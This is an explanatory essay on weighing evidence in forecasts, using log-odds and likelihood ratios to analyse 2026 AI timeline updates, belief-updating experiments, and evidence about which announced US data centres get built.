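A forecaster can add the logarithms of likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, which makes a long list of evidence easier to handle. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, where codebreakers added up such scores to judge whether a guess about a cipher setting was right. Turing's unit, the ban, was a tenfold change in the odds. Good thought a tenth of a ban, a ratio of about 1.26, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice.

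With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(likelihood ratio)

A 30% prior has log-odds of −1.22 bits. The notice has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it adds 2 bits, and the total of 0.78 bits converts back to 63%. An announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 adds 0.42 bits, so about five independent announcements like it would equal one notice.

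Bits also show how much evidence an unlikely claim needs. Going from 1% to 50% takes 6.6 bits, a combined likelihood ratio of 99. One bit raises a forecast of 50% to 67%, but it raises 5% to only 9.5% and 95% to only 97.4%. A forecaster who compares evidence by how many percentage points it moved her forecast will therefore underrate evidence she received when her forecast was already near 0% or 100%.

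### Overlapping evidence and missing news

Adding bits is safe only if each item is judged in the light of those already counted. For two items the rule is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second among cases that already have the first

Suppose the lab also cuts the price of its current model. Labs often discount a model they are retiring, regardless of when its successor arrives, so the forecaster should compare only cases that also have a notice. If 90% of on-time releases and 75% of the others in that group come with a price cut, the cut adds a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying this by the notice's ratio of 4 gives 4.8, and a forecast of 67%. Across all cases, price cuts appear in 50% of those where a release is on time and 20% of those where it is not, a ratio of 2.5. Using that ratio instead would give a combined ratio of 10 and a forecast of 81%, which is too high because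 it ignores the overlap between the two pieces of evidence.

A forecaster who counts repeated reports of one fact as separate evidence makes a larger error with each added report. Ten unrelated items with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of 6.2, but ten articles that repeat one such item have a combined ratio of only 1.2.

Overlap can also make a pair of signals stronger evidence than their separate ratios imply. Suppose two acts that take substantial resources each appear in 60% of true cases and 30% of false ones, giving each a ratio of 2. If bluffers usually have the resources for one but not both, the pair might appear in 36% of true cases and only 3% of false ones. The pair's ratio would then be 12, rather than the 4 obtained by multiplying the separate ratios.

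The absence of news is also evidence, as it was for the Georgia campus. In the example, 60% of on-time releases and 90% of the others come without a notice, so the absence of one has a ratio of 0.67 and lowers her forecast from 30% to 22%. She can check that her estimates are consistent before she knows whether a notice will appear. The chance of a notice is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. A 19% chance of moving to 63% and an 81% chance of moving to 22% average out to her original 30%. If she would rise to 63% on a notice but stay at 30% without one, her estimates are inconsistent.

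Evidence from silence usually builds up slowly. Suppose a public sign has a 10% chance of appearing each week if a release is on time, and a 2% chance if it isn't. One quiet week has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which barely changes a forecast. Eight quiet weeks have a ratio of 0.51 and lower a 30% forecast to 18%. A forecaster who revises only when something happens will miss this decline.

### The limit set by an unseen middle link

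Much of the evidence about AI bears on a hypothesis only through something outsiders can't observe, such as what a company's leaders believe. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will write nearly all software by 2029, and B the leaders' sincere belief that it will. Suppose leaders would hold this belief in 90% of worlds where H is true and, because optimism is common in the industry, in 60% of worlds where H is false.

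Now let E be evidence about the belief, such as a leaked memo, and let r be its likelihood ratio for B. If E bears on H only through B, then

P(E | H) = 0.9 × P(E | B) + 0.1 × P(E | not B)

and the same formula with 0.6 and 0.4 gives P(E | not H). Dividing both by P(E | not B), and then one by the other, gives

likelihood ratio for H = (0.9r + 0.1) / (0.6r + 0.4)

The ratio for H is 1.38 if r is 6 and 1.49 if r is 100. It never exceeds 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, however large r becomes. The memo with r = 6 raises a 30% forecast of H to 37%, and perfect proof of the belief would raise it only to 39%. Once the leaders' sincerity is fairly clear, more proof of it changes the forecast very little. This limit is especially important for purchases of chips.

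Learning that leaders don't hold the belief would have a much larger effect. They would lack it in 10% of worlds where H is true and 40% of worlds where H is false, a ratio of 0.25, which would lower the forecast from 30% to 10%. When a belief is common whether or not it is correct, finding that someone well placed doesn't share it is more informative than finding that they do.

A second hidden link lowers the ceiling further. Suppose the evidence proves only that the company has drawn up a plan, and that such plans exist in 90% of cases where the leaders hold the belief and 60% of cases where they don't. The plan then exists in 87% of cases where H is true and 78% of cases where it is false, so even perfect proof of the plan has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12 for H. The ceiling disappears only if the evidence also bears on H in another way, as it would if the memo included test results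 from an unreleased model.

### How people misjudge strong and weak evidence

People tend to make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024). In their simplest treatment, 500 people learned that a computer had chosen one of two decks of cards, with equal probability. For example, one deck might hold 202 diamonds and 135 spades, and the other 135 diamonds and 202 spades. After seeing one card from the chosen deck, they stated the chance that it came from each deck.

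A diamond in this example has a likelihood ratio of 202/135, or 1.5. Its diagnosticity, meaning the chance that a card points to the right deck, is 60%. Augenblick and colleagues changed the mix of cards to create 16 strengths of evidence, with ratios from about 1.02 to about 20. On average, participants overreacted when the diagnosticity was below about 64% (a ratio of 1.8) and underreacted above it. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but a 2019 survey of 21 papers, with about 500 experimental treatments, included no treatments in which people saw a single signal, such as one card, with a diagnosticity below 60%.

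The curve that fits the answers best is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies it to a forecaster who starts at 30%, although the participants in this treatment all started at 50%.

| True ratio | Treated as | Correct forecast | Forecast on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 46% | 45% |
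| 4 | 3.1 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 90% | 76% |

The error for strong evidence is more obvious, because a single item leaves the forecast 14 points too low. Overrating one weak item does little harm. But if a forecaster handled ten unrelated items one at a time, each with a ratio of 1.1, and made the same error with each, she would get a combined ratio of 4.4 instead of 2.6. Her forecast would go from 30% to 65%, when it should reach only 53%.

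People also buy too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues describe a treatment in which participants could buy up to three cards before guessing. At a diagnosticity of 0.55 or less, the best choice was to buy none, yet most people bought at least one. At 0.73, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% of people bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but not why people bought too few cards when the evidence was stronger. A forecaster would make a similar mistake by reading every rumour about a lab and never looking up its regulatory filings.

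Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people know which way a piece of news points but not how far it should move them, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards what they think is normal. If so, the switching point should vary with the setting, and it does. In a follow-up with 500 people and unequal priors, the exponent was 0.61 and the switch came at a diagnosticity of 0.68, a ratio of about 2.1.

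In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. The fitted curve shows them overreacting at low ratios and underreacting once the ratio passed only about 1.2. The fans gave first-quarter baskets about 1.6 times the weight that a statistical calculator did, and fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds of the calculator's weight. Nobody has measured where overreaction turns into underreaction for news about AI, so a forecaster can't just invert the card-deck curve to correct her estimates.

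Participants overweighted weak evidence less in later rounds of the card task, and those who did better on a short test of careful reasoning made smaller errors in both directions.

To see whether real money removes the bias, the same researchers studied sports betting and options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They couldn't observe the true strength of the news in these markets, so they used a property of Bayes' rule that holds whatever the news is. If p is the forecast probability of an event, p(1 − p) measures the forecast's uncertainty. For someone who updates correctly, the expected squared change in p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Both are 0.026 in the example of the lab's notice. A forecaster is overreacting if the squared change is larger on average than the fall in uncertainty, and underreacting if it is smaller.

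The betting data covered about 260,000 events in five sports, and the options data covered 955 expiry dates. Prices moved too much early on, when each piece of news revealed little about the final result, and generally too little near the end, when news revealed more. For the S&P 500, the switch from too much movement to too little came about two weeks before the options expired. The market evidence is harder to interpret than the card experiments, because prices can also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and other biases can cause excess movement. But it suggests that forecasters are most likely to overreact to daily news when the question is about AI in 2030 or later.

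A forecaster can run the same test on her own record. Going from 30% to 33% and back adds 0.0018 to the movement and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. One such reversal doesn't show that she overreacted, because correct updating also produces reversals. But if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty across many questions, she is probably reacting too strongly.

The weak-and-strong pattern doesn't always hold. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, by Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), compared two tasks that used the same information. People underreacted when they inferred a hidden state and overreacted when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. Similarly, a forecaster who reads an article about an AI lab could update too little on whether the lab is behind schedule and too much on its next release date. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, by Ba, Bohren and Imas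 (2024), predicts overreaction in complex environments, which would include most of AI. A newer model, in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, produces the weak-and-strong pattern when people neglect one feature of the evidence, but not necessarily when they neglect several.

A related error is misjudging how much evidence there is. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. (Good's "weight of evidence" combines the two.) They asked people to judge whether a coin that landed on one side 60% of the time when spun was biased towards heads or tails. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 are equally good evidence of a bias towards heads, because both have five more heads than tails and so a likelihood ratio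 of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. But people were much more confident after the five heads.

In an experiment with cards, Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. A single spectacular AI demonstration may therefore impress forecasters more than a long record of met deadlines, each slightly favourable, even when the two have the same likelihood ratio.

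Good forecasters seem to avoid some of these errors by adjusting their forecasts in small steps. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Weaker ones tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

Small updates work when most news is weak, but they are the wrong response to strong evidence. If a signed contract justifies a large increase in a probability and the forecaster spreads that increase over two months without learning anything else, the forecast will be too low throughout.

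### What moved published AI forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons when it changes a forecast. It forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

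Most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasons come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR had revised its method, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland also reanalysed the existing data and cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

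Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The update gives no likelihood ratios. It reports the results of rerunning a model with changed inputs, which is a reasonable way to handle evidence about a trend. A reader can still work out a rough ratio. Kokotajlo's new median means he gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028. If he had given 35% three months earlier, everything that changed his mind in between has a combined ratio of 1.9, or 0.9 bits. If he had given 25%, the ratio is 3. Some of the change came from rethinking old data, so the ratio for the news alone would be smaller.

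Their reasons also overlap. The revised method, the new models and the reanalysis all concern one series of measurements, and the authors sensibly combined them in a single doubling time. Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast both through its measured time horizon and through his impression of it. That counts the same evidence twice, unless he learned something from using the model that the measurement didn't capture.

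The authors gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated research even sooner. They argue that if nobody at these companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the existence of some believers must be evidence for it. This is correct, but the evidence can be very weak. Suppose there would be at least one believer in 99% of worlds where an automated coder arrives by 2029 and in 90% of worlds where it doesn't. Finding no believers would multiply the odds of it arriving by 2029 by 0.1, while finding some multiplies them by only 1.1.

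In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, based on companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their software engineers. The update has no likelihood ratios either, but it includes enough inputs for a reader to test. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

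His result depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic had found 4. The same calculation gives 33 months if it starts from 1.2 and 13 months if it starts from 4. A better measurement of today's uplift would therefore help narrow down the date more than most of the year's announcements.

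Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the methods would agree if they were wrong. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and the update concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own inputs for that method. If the methods would agree 90% of the time when their date is about right and 60% of the time when it is well off, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

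Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that reality was going about 75% as fast as the scenario, which made him move his date one month earlier. This comparison doesn't test the scenario against a rival hypothesis. Events that fit a slowed-down *AI 2027* may fit equally well with a story in which progress continues for a while and then stalls. Only observations on which the two stories differ can favour one over the other, and predictions about such observations need careful wording in advance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided within months that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than expected.

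Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Both changes are about 10 percentage points, but in log-odds he took 0.6 bits off the earlier date and nearly 1.2 bits off the later one, so he adjusted the model's long-range forecast almost twice as much.

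## How much announced computing capacity gets built?

Utilities and satellite firms record how many data-centre projects get past each stage, and forecasters can use these counts. According to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), developers have announced 300 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity for 2027 to 2030. Rystad expects them to add 121 GW in those years, or about 40%. The expected share is higher for earlier dates. Rystad expects 49 GW of the 191 GW planned for 2029 and 2030 (26%), which leaves 72 GW of the 109 GW planned for 2027 and 2028 (66%).

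Those averages are forecasts rather than results, and they mix half-finished campuses with ones that are only planned. A forecaster judging a single project can do better by finding out how far along it is.

### The stages of commitment

| Stage | What the builder commits | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Almost nothing | Whether it names a site, a customer and a source of power |
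| Grid request | Little or nothing, until recently | Usually only a utility's total |
| Paid study | A fee, often under $100,000 | Totals in regulatory filings |
| Signed power contract | Minimum payments for a decade or more, often with collateral | That the contract exists, but often not its terms |
| Equipment order | Deposits | Very little, apart from hints in permit applications |
| Construction | Most of the cost of the site | Cleared land, buildings and cooling equipment in satellite images |
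| Power switched on | Everything, including the chips | Heat in thermal images, company and utility reports |

A developer's costs rise most steeply near the end of a project. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that a developer spends less than $1 million per megawatt before construction. A year's wait for power after the chips arrive costs between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt. For a 500-megawatt site, that is less than $500 million before construction and at least $4.2 billion for the year's wait.

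The details a press release leaves out are often the most informative. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no news of it since. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centres. In their experience, a project leaves the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits.

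Negotiations aren't binding either. Sightline Climate (2026) reported in its newsletter that OpenAI and Oracle spent months discussing an expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, then dropped the plan before signing. Construction in Abilene continued, and in October 2026 the site's developer, Crusoe, started a 450 MW building there for Microsoft, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Whether OpenAI would expand in Abilene was therefore a separate forecasting question from whether the site would expand.

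Equipment orders are the hardest stage to see from outside, though permit applications sometimes show whether they have been placed. The application for a gas plant at Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico listed two types of turbine, "depending on availability for purchase", so the turbines had not yet been bought. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would get the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029, mainly because the gas pipeline has stalled.

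The stages don't always come in this order. Large cloud companies now reserve transformers before they start building, and about half of the capacity planned in Texas will generate some or all of its own power. So a missing grid contract is weaker evidence against a project in Texas than against one in Ohio.

### How Epoch AI measures construction

Construction is the first stage that outsiders can check without relying on the builder or a utility. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this for the largest American sites, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains the method. Chips produce so much heat that a large site needs rows of chillers or cooling towers, which are difficult to hide. Researchers measure this equipment in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power the site can use, then compare the estimate with permits and company disclosures.

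The estimate is for the whole facility, which typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. A 1 GW site therefore has roughly 770 MW for computers. A forecaster should check which figure a headline uses.

Images show only what exists on the day, so Epoch AI needs permits and disclosures for the dates of later phases. But counting the chillers in an image can show that a statement was too optimistic. In September 2025 an executive at DataOne, which was building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, said that a 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw in an image from 15 December that the chillers for the second 25 megawatts were still not in place. DataOne had promised 100 megawatts by the end of that year.

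Chillers show how much heat a site could remove, but not whether the site is running. SynMax, another satellite-data firm, checks some sites by flying drones with thermal cameras over them, according to its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*.

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW in 2026: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in January, xAI's Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's Fayetteville in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and OpenAI's Abilene in July. All five dates had passed by 4 September 2026, when Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at about 946 MW. On these figures, no site had reached 1 GW. Colossus 2 was about 5% short, so the result would have been different for a threshold of 900 MW.

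Epoch AI also found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The lower figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which turned out to be more than six months too short. These times are most useful for ruling out early completion dates. If construction at a site has not started by December 2026, a forecaster can give very low odds to it reaching 1 GW by the end of 2027.

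### What happened when AEP Ohio charged a fee

AEP Ohio, Ohio's largest utility, stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023 because it could not keep up with the requests. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers wanted 30 GW (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). All the utility's existing customers together need about 10 GW at peak.

AEP Ohio had asked its regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for a special tariff in May 2024. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others signed a rival settlement that October, but PUCO (2025) adopted AEP Ohio's version in July 2025. The opponents included some of the companies most likely to build. Even companies that plan to build dislike paying for a costly signal, so a forecaster shouldn't take opposition to a fee as a sign of bluffing.

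*Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*, a summary by the law firm Vorys, sets out the tariff's terms. A data centre above 25 megawatts must pay for up to 85% of the capacity it contracts for, even if it doesn't use it, up from 65% before. The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years plus at least eight more years. The data centre can leave after the fifth of those eight years by paying three years of minimum charges. On the shortest contract, only three years remain at that point, so leaving early saves nothing in minimum charges, which closes the kind of loophole that weakens Georgia Power's contracts.

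Applicants also had to own the site or hold exclusive rights to it. They had 45 days to request a study and pay a non-refundable fee, which Vorys put at $10,000 to $100,000. After the study, they had 60 days to sign. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026) gives the results from the utility's 12 February 2026 letter to PUCO.

| Step | Power | Share of the original queue |
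|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 GW | 100% |
| Paid for a study (36 sites) | 13.0 GW | 43% |
| Signed a contract | 5.6 GW | 19% |

These figures show how strongly paying the fee predicts that an applicant will sign. Applicants could not sign without a study, so they had paid the fee for all 5.6 GW they signed for. They had also paid it for 7.4 GW, or 30%, of the 24.4 GW they never signed for. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Payment raises the chance of a signature from 19% to 43%, while failure to pay lowers it to zero.

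Projects are counted by power capacity, so a few large ones can change the ratio. One more 10 GW project that paid and then dropped out would have lowered it to about 2.

It is odd that such a small fee removed 17 GW. The average site in the study group was about 360 megawatts, so even $100,000 comes to less than $300 per megawatt. The earlier requests may have cost their senders almost nothing and been worth little to them. But applicants also knew that they needed a site and that a long contract would follow, and some must have left for those reasons. The 3.3 ratio is for a fee combined with these conditions, and a fee alone might sort applicants less well.

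Some requests were also duplicates. Developers often pursue several locations at once and build wherever they get permits and power first, so a withdrawn request does not always mean a cancelled data centre. Nieboer points out that this can make a queue grow just when building becomes harder. A developer that needs five sites and expects half of its applications to succeed will file ten. If it later expects only a quarter to succeed, it will file 20, and the queue will double with no extra data centres.

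The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the 30 GW was inflated from the start. Its president, quoted by Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, called it a "speculative claim to the media" that the utility never used for planning. The association is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, so it is not a neutral source, but the size of the queue is indeed uncertain. *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a set of slides from the utility's parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), puts the queue at 38 GW. The ratio rises to 4.4 with that figure and falls to 1.9 if only 20 GW of the requests were genuine.

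The forecast for an applicant who has paid is 43% in all three cases, because 5.6 GW of the 13.0 GW that paid went on to sign, whatever the size of the queue. A larger queue lowers the prior and raises the ratio by amounts that cancel out. The dispute affects only forecasts for applicants who have not yet reached the fee stage.

AEP's slides also support the manufacturers' position on one point. For its planning forecast, the company took the 13.0 GW requested by customers who had paid, rather than the whole queue, and multiplied it by 85% to get 11.1 GW. That was still too high, since the same calculation using the power that customers later signed for gives 4.8 GW.

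### Texas and Senate Bill 6

Texas has a much longer queue. In April 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested power.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 introduced a filter like Ohio's. Applicants must document control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept that the grid operator may cut their power in an emergency. The minimum fee works out to $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus. Virginia will demand collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt on contracts signed from January 2027, or up to $1.5 billion for the same campus. In Texas, the proof of site control probably screens out more speculative projects than the fee does, because a speculator can afford five fees more easily than five sites.

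Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed once the law took effect. They class 311 GW of Texan data-centre demand as "phantom". If they are right, about 13% of the data-centre demand in the queue is real. That is similar to Ohio's 19%, but it is one firm's judgement of which projects are real, while Ohio's figure is a count of signatures. To work out a ratio for Texas, a forecaster would need to know how much of the queued demand came from developers who paid the fee, and how much of that they went on to sign for. ERCOT stopped approving large new connections in August and was due to publish an audit by 10 December 2026.

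### From contract to power

The utility AEP treats a signed contract as enough to show that demand is real. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) reports that by February 2026 AEP's contracted demand across all its states had doubled in four months to 56 GW, and that its chief executive told investors none of it was speculative because customers had signed for all of it. By October the total was 84 GW, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). AEP had by then raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion. It has a financial reason to believe its customers, because a regulated utility earns a return on what it invests.

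Those 84 GW equal 69% of the capacity that Rystad expects the whole country to add from 2027 to 2030. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) reports that utilities nationwide had 303 GW of commitments they considered highly likely in early 2026, two and a half times Rystad's national forecast. Some contracts are for the 2030s, so the gap is not a failure rate. AEP Ohio, for example, expects its contracted projects to come online by 2035. But if Rystad is even roughly right, much of the contracted power will be delivered late or not at all.

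Most of AEP's latest increase came from one project, a 10.4 GW campus that the developer SB Energy is planning in Piketon, Ohio. That is nearly twice what all the other applicants signed for in the tariff's first round. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, and AEP Ohio (2026) expects power to reach the site in 2029. The first phase, which Nvidia is backing for OpenAI, is only 4.25 GW, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). A forecaster who entered 10.4 GW for 2029 would be counting phases that the tenant may never take up.

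The tariff contracts in Ohio are too new to show what share of signed projects become working data centres, so for now a forecaster has to estimate that share. An estimate of 60% to 80% implies a 26% to 35% chance that an applicant who has only paid for a study will build.

### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate was tracking 777 data centres of more than 50 MW, announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be delayed past the end of the year. It took its base rate from 2025, when 26% of the expected capacity was late and the developers of another 10% of projects had moved their dates.

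Sightline's forecast was more optimistic than its own data suggested. The other 11 GW, or 69% of the total, showed no sign of construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. For even half of the 16 GW to open on time, developers would have had to start and finish 3 GW in about ten months. Either Sightline expected some projects to be built very fast, or it suspected that it had missed some construction.

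Press accounts reported Sightline's forecast imprecisely. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) applied the 30–50% to projects, whereas Sightline had applied it to capacity. Some outlets later changed "delayed" to "delayed or cancelled", though Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media (2026). Nine is probably too low, since developers often abandon a site without telling anyone. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from the firm Currence with the same figures as Sightline's (777 sites, 16 GW, 5 GW and 30–50%). A forecaster should count the two outlooks as one piece of evidence.

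SynMax's satellite images seemed to offer separate support. In April the Financial Times used them to report that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes two of the sites, both in Texas and linked to OpenAI. Oracle's ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County was due in the second half of the year, but builders had cleared six plots and started work on one. In Milam County, only one building of a 1.2 GW campus was under construction.

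OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all said they were on schedule. They had a strong incentive to say so whether or not it was true, so their denials have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The images are better evidence because they don't depend on what the companies choose to say.

In a June reply from SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline had inflated its denominator with speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. One was Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to have 300 MW running that year. Its developer's website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no construction. They also argued that Sightline had missed real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. In six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for the big cloud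 companies' own sites and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, and a forecast that hardly changes may still be wrong. The examples are still persuasive because anyone can look up a website or a satellite image.

Later counts support SemiAnalysis on how much capacity was under construction. Cleanview, which also uses satellite images, found 58 GW under construction in the United States in November 2026 and 65 GW in operation. The data firm Aterio counted 86 GW under construction, according to Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch*. The property company CBRE had counted only 5.99 GW at the end of 2025, according to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. Developers started 38 GW in the 12 months to November, which explains some of that gap, but the firms must also be counting different things. A forecast question about capacity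 "under construction" therefore means very little unless it specifies which tracker's count will settle it.

### Scoring the three forecasts

A full count for 2026 has to wait until the year is over, but SynMax has published a test that overlaps with it. The firm took a list from September 2025 of 168 projects, with 11 GW between them, that were due to open by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. Across the whole market, however, about 10 GW opened, because projects that joined the list later supplied 5.3 GW. (The two parts add up to slightly more than 10, so the figures are approximate.)

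| Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Nearest result | Provisional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 30–50% of capacity late | 50% of listed capacity late | Right, at the top of its range |
| SynMax | About 40% of projects more than three months late | At least 39% of listed projects late | Plausible, but the test has no three-month count |
| SemiAnalysis | Total capacity close to its earlier forecast | About 10 GW opened, against 11 GW listed | Right that delays need not shrink the total, but its own total is not public |

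Sightline's forecast covered the world and SynMax's list began in the previous autumn, so the two are only roughly comparable. Someone who gave each listed gigawatt a 40% chance of being late, the middle of Sightline's range, would have had a Brier score of 0.26. Someone who believed every announced date would have scored 0.50, and the best possible score without knowing anything about individual projects was 0.25.

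SemiAnalysis and Sightline were largely answering different questions. A named project on the September list had about an even chance of opening on time, yet total capacity came within about 10% of the list's figure. An investor in one campus needed to know the odds for a single project, while a forecaster of national computing capacity needed the total. SemiAnalysis's stronger claim, that genuine projects were keeping to their dates, remains untested because SynMax did not separate genuine projects from speculative ones.

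The test also shows how much a satellite image can improve the forecast for a single project. SynMax estimates the earliest date each site could be finished, given the construction done so far. Among projects officially due before that date, about 2.17 GW was late and 0.03 GW was on time. Since the full list had equal amounts of late and on-time capacity, the likelihood ratio in favour of a delay is 2.17/0.03, or about 72. Among projects officially due between SynMax's earliest and median estimates, 2.6 GW was late and 0.7 GW was on time, a ratio of only 3.7.

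The ratio of 72 is fragile. It comes from 12 projects, of which only a single 30-megawatt building opened on time, and SynMax evaluated its own work. If another 100 megawatts in that group had opened on time, the ratio would have been about 16, which would still raise an even chance of delay to 94%.

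## What does spending on hardware say about how capable AI will become?

A satellite image can show whether a data centre exists, but not what the AI inside it will be able to do. Forecasting capability from hardware spending requires three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that a purchase shows what the buyer believes, that the belief is right, and that more computing power will produce the capability in question.

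### What four companies spent in 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital expenditure, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars, with Microsoft's spending worked out from the total.

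| Company | January plan for 2026 | October plan for 2026 | Spent July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | more than 210 |

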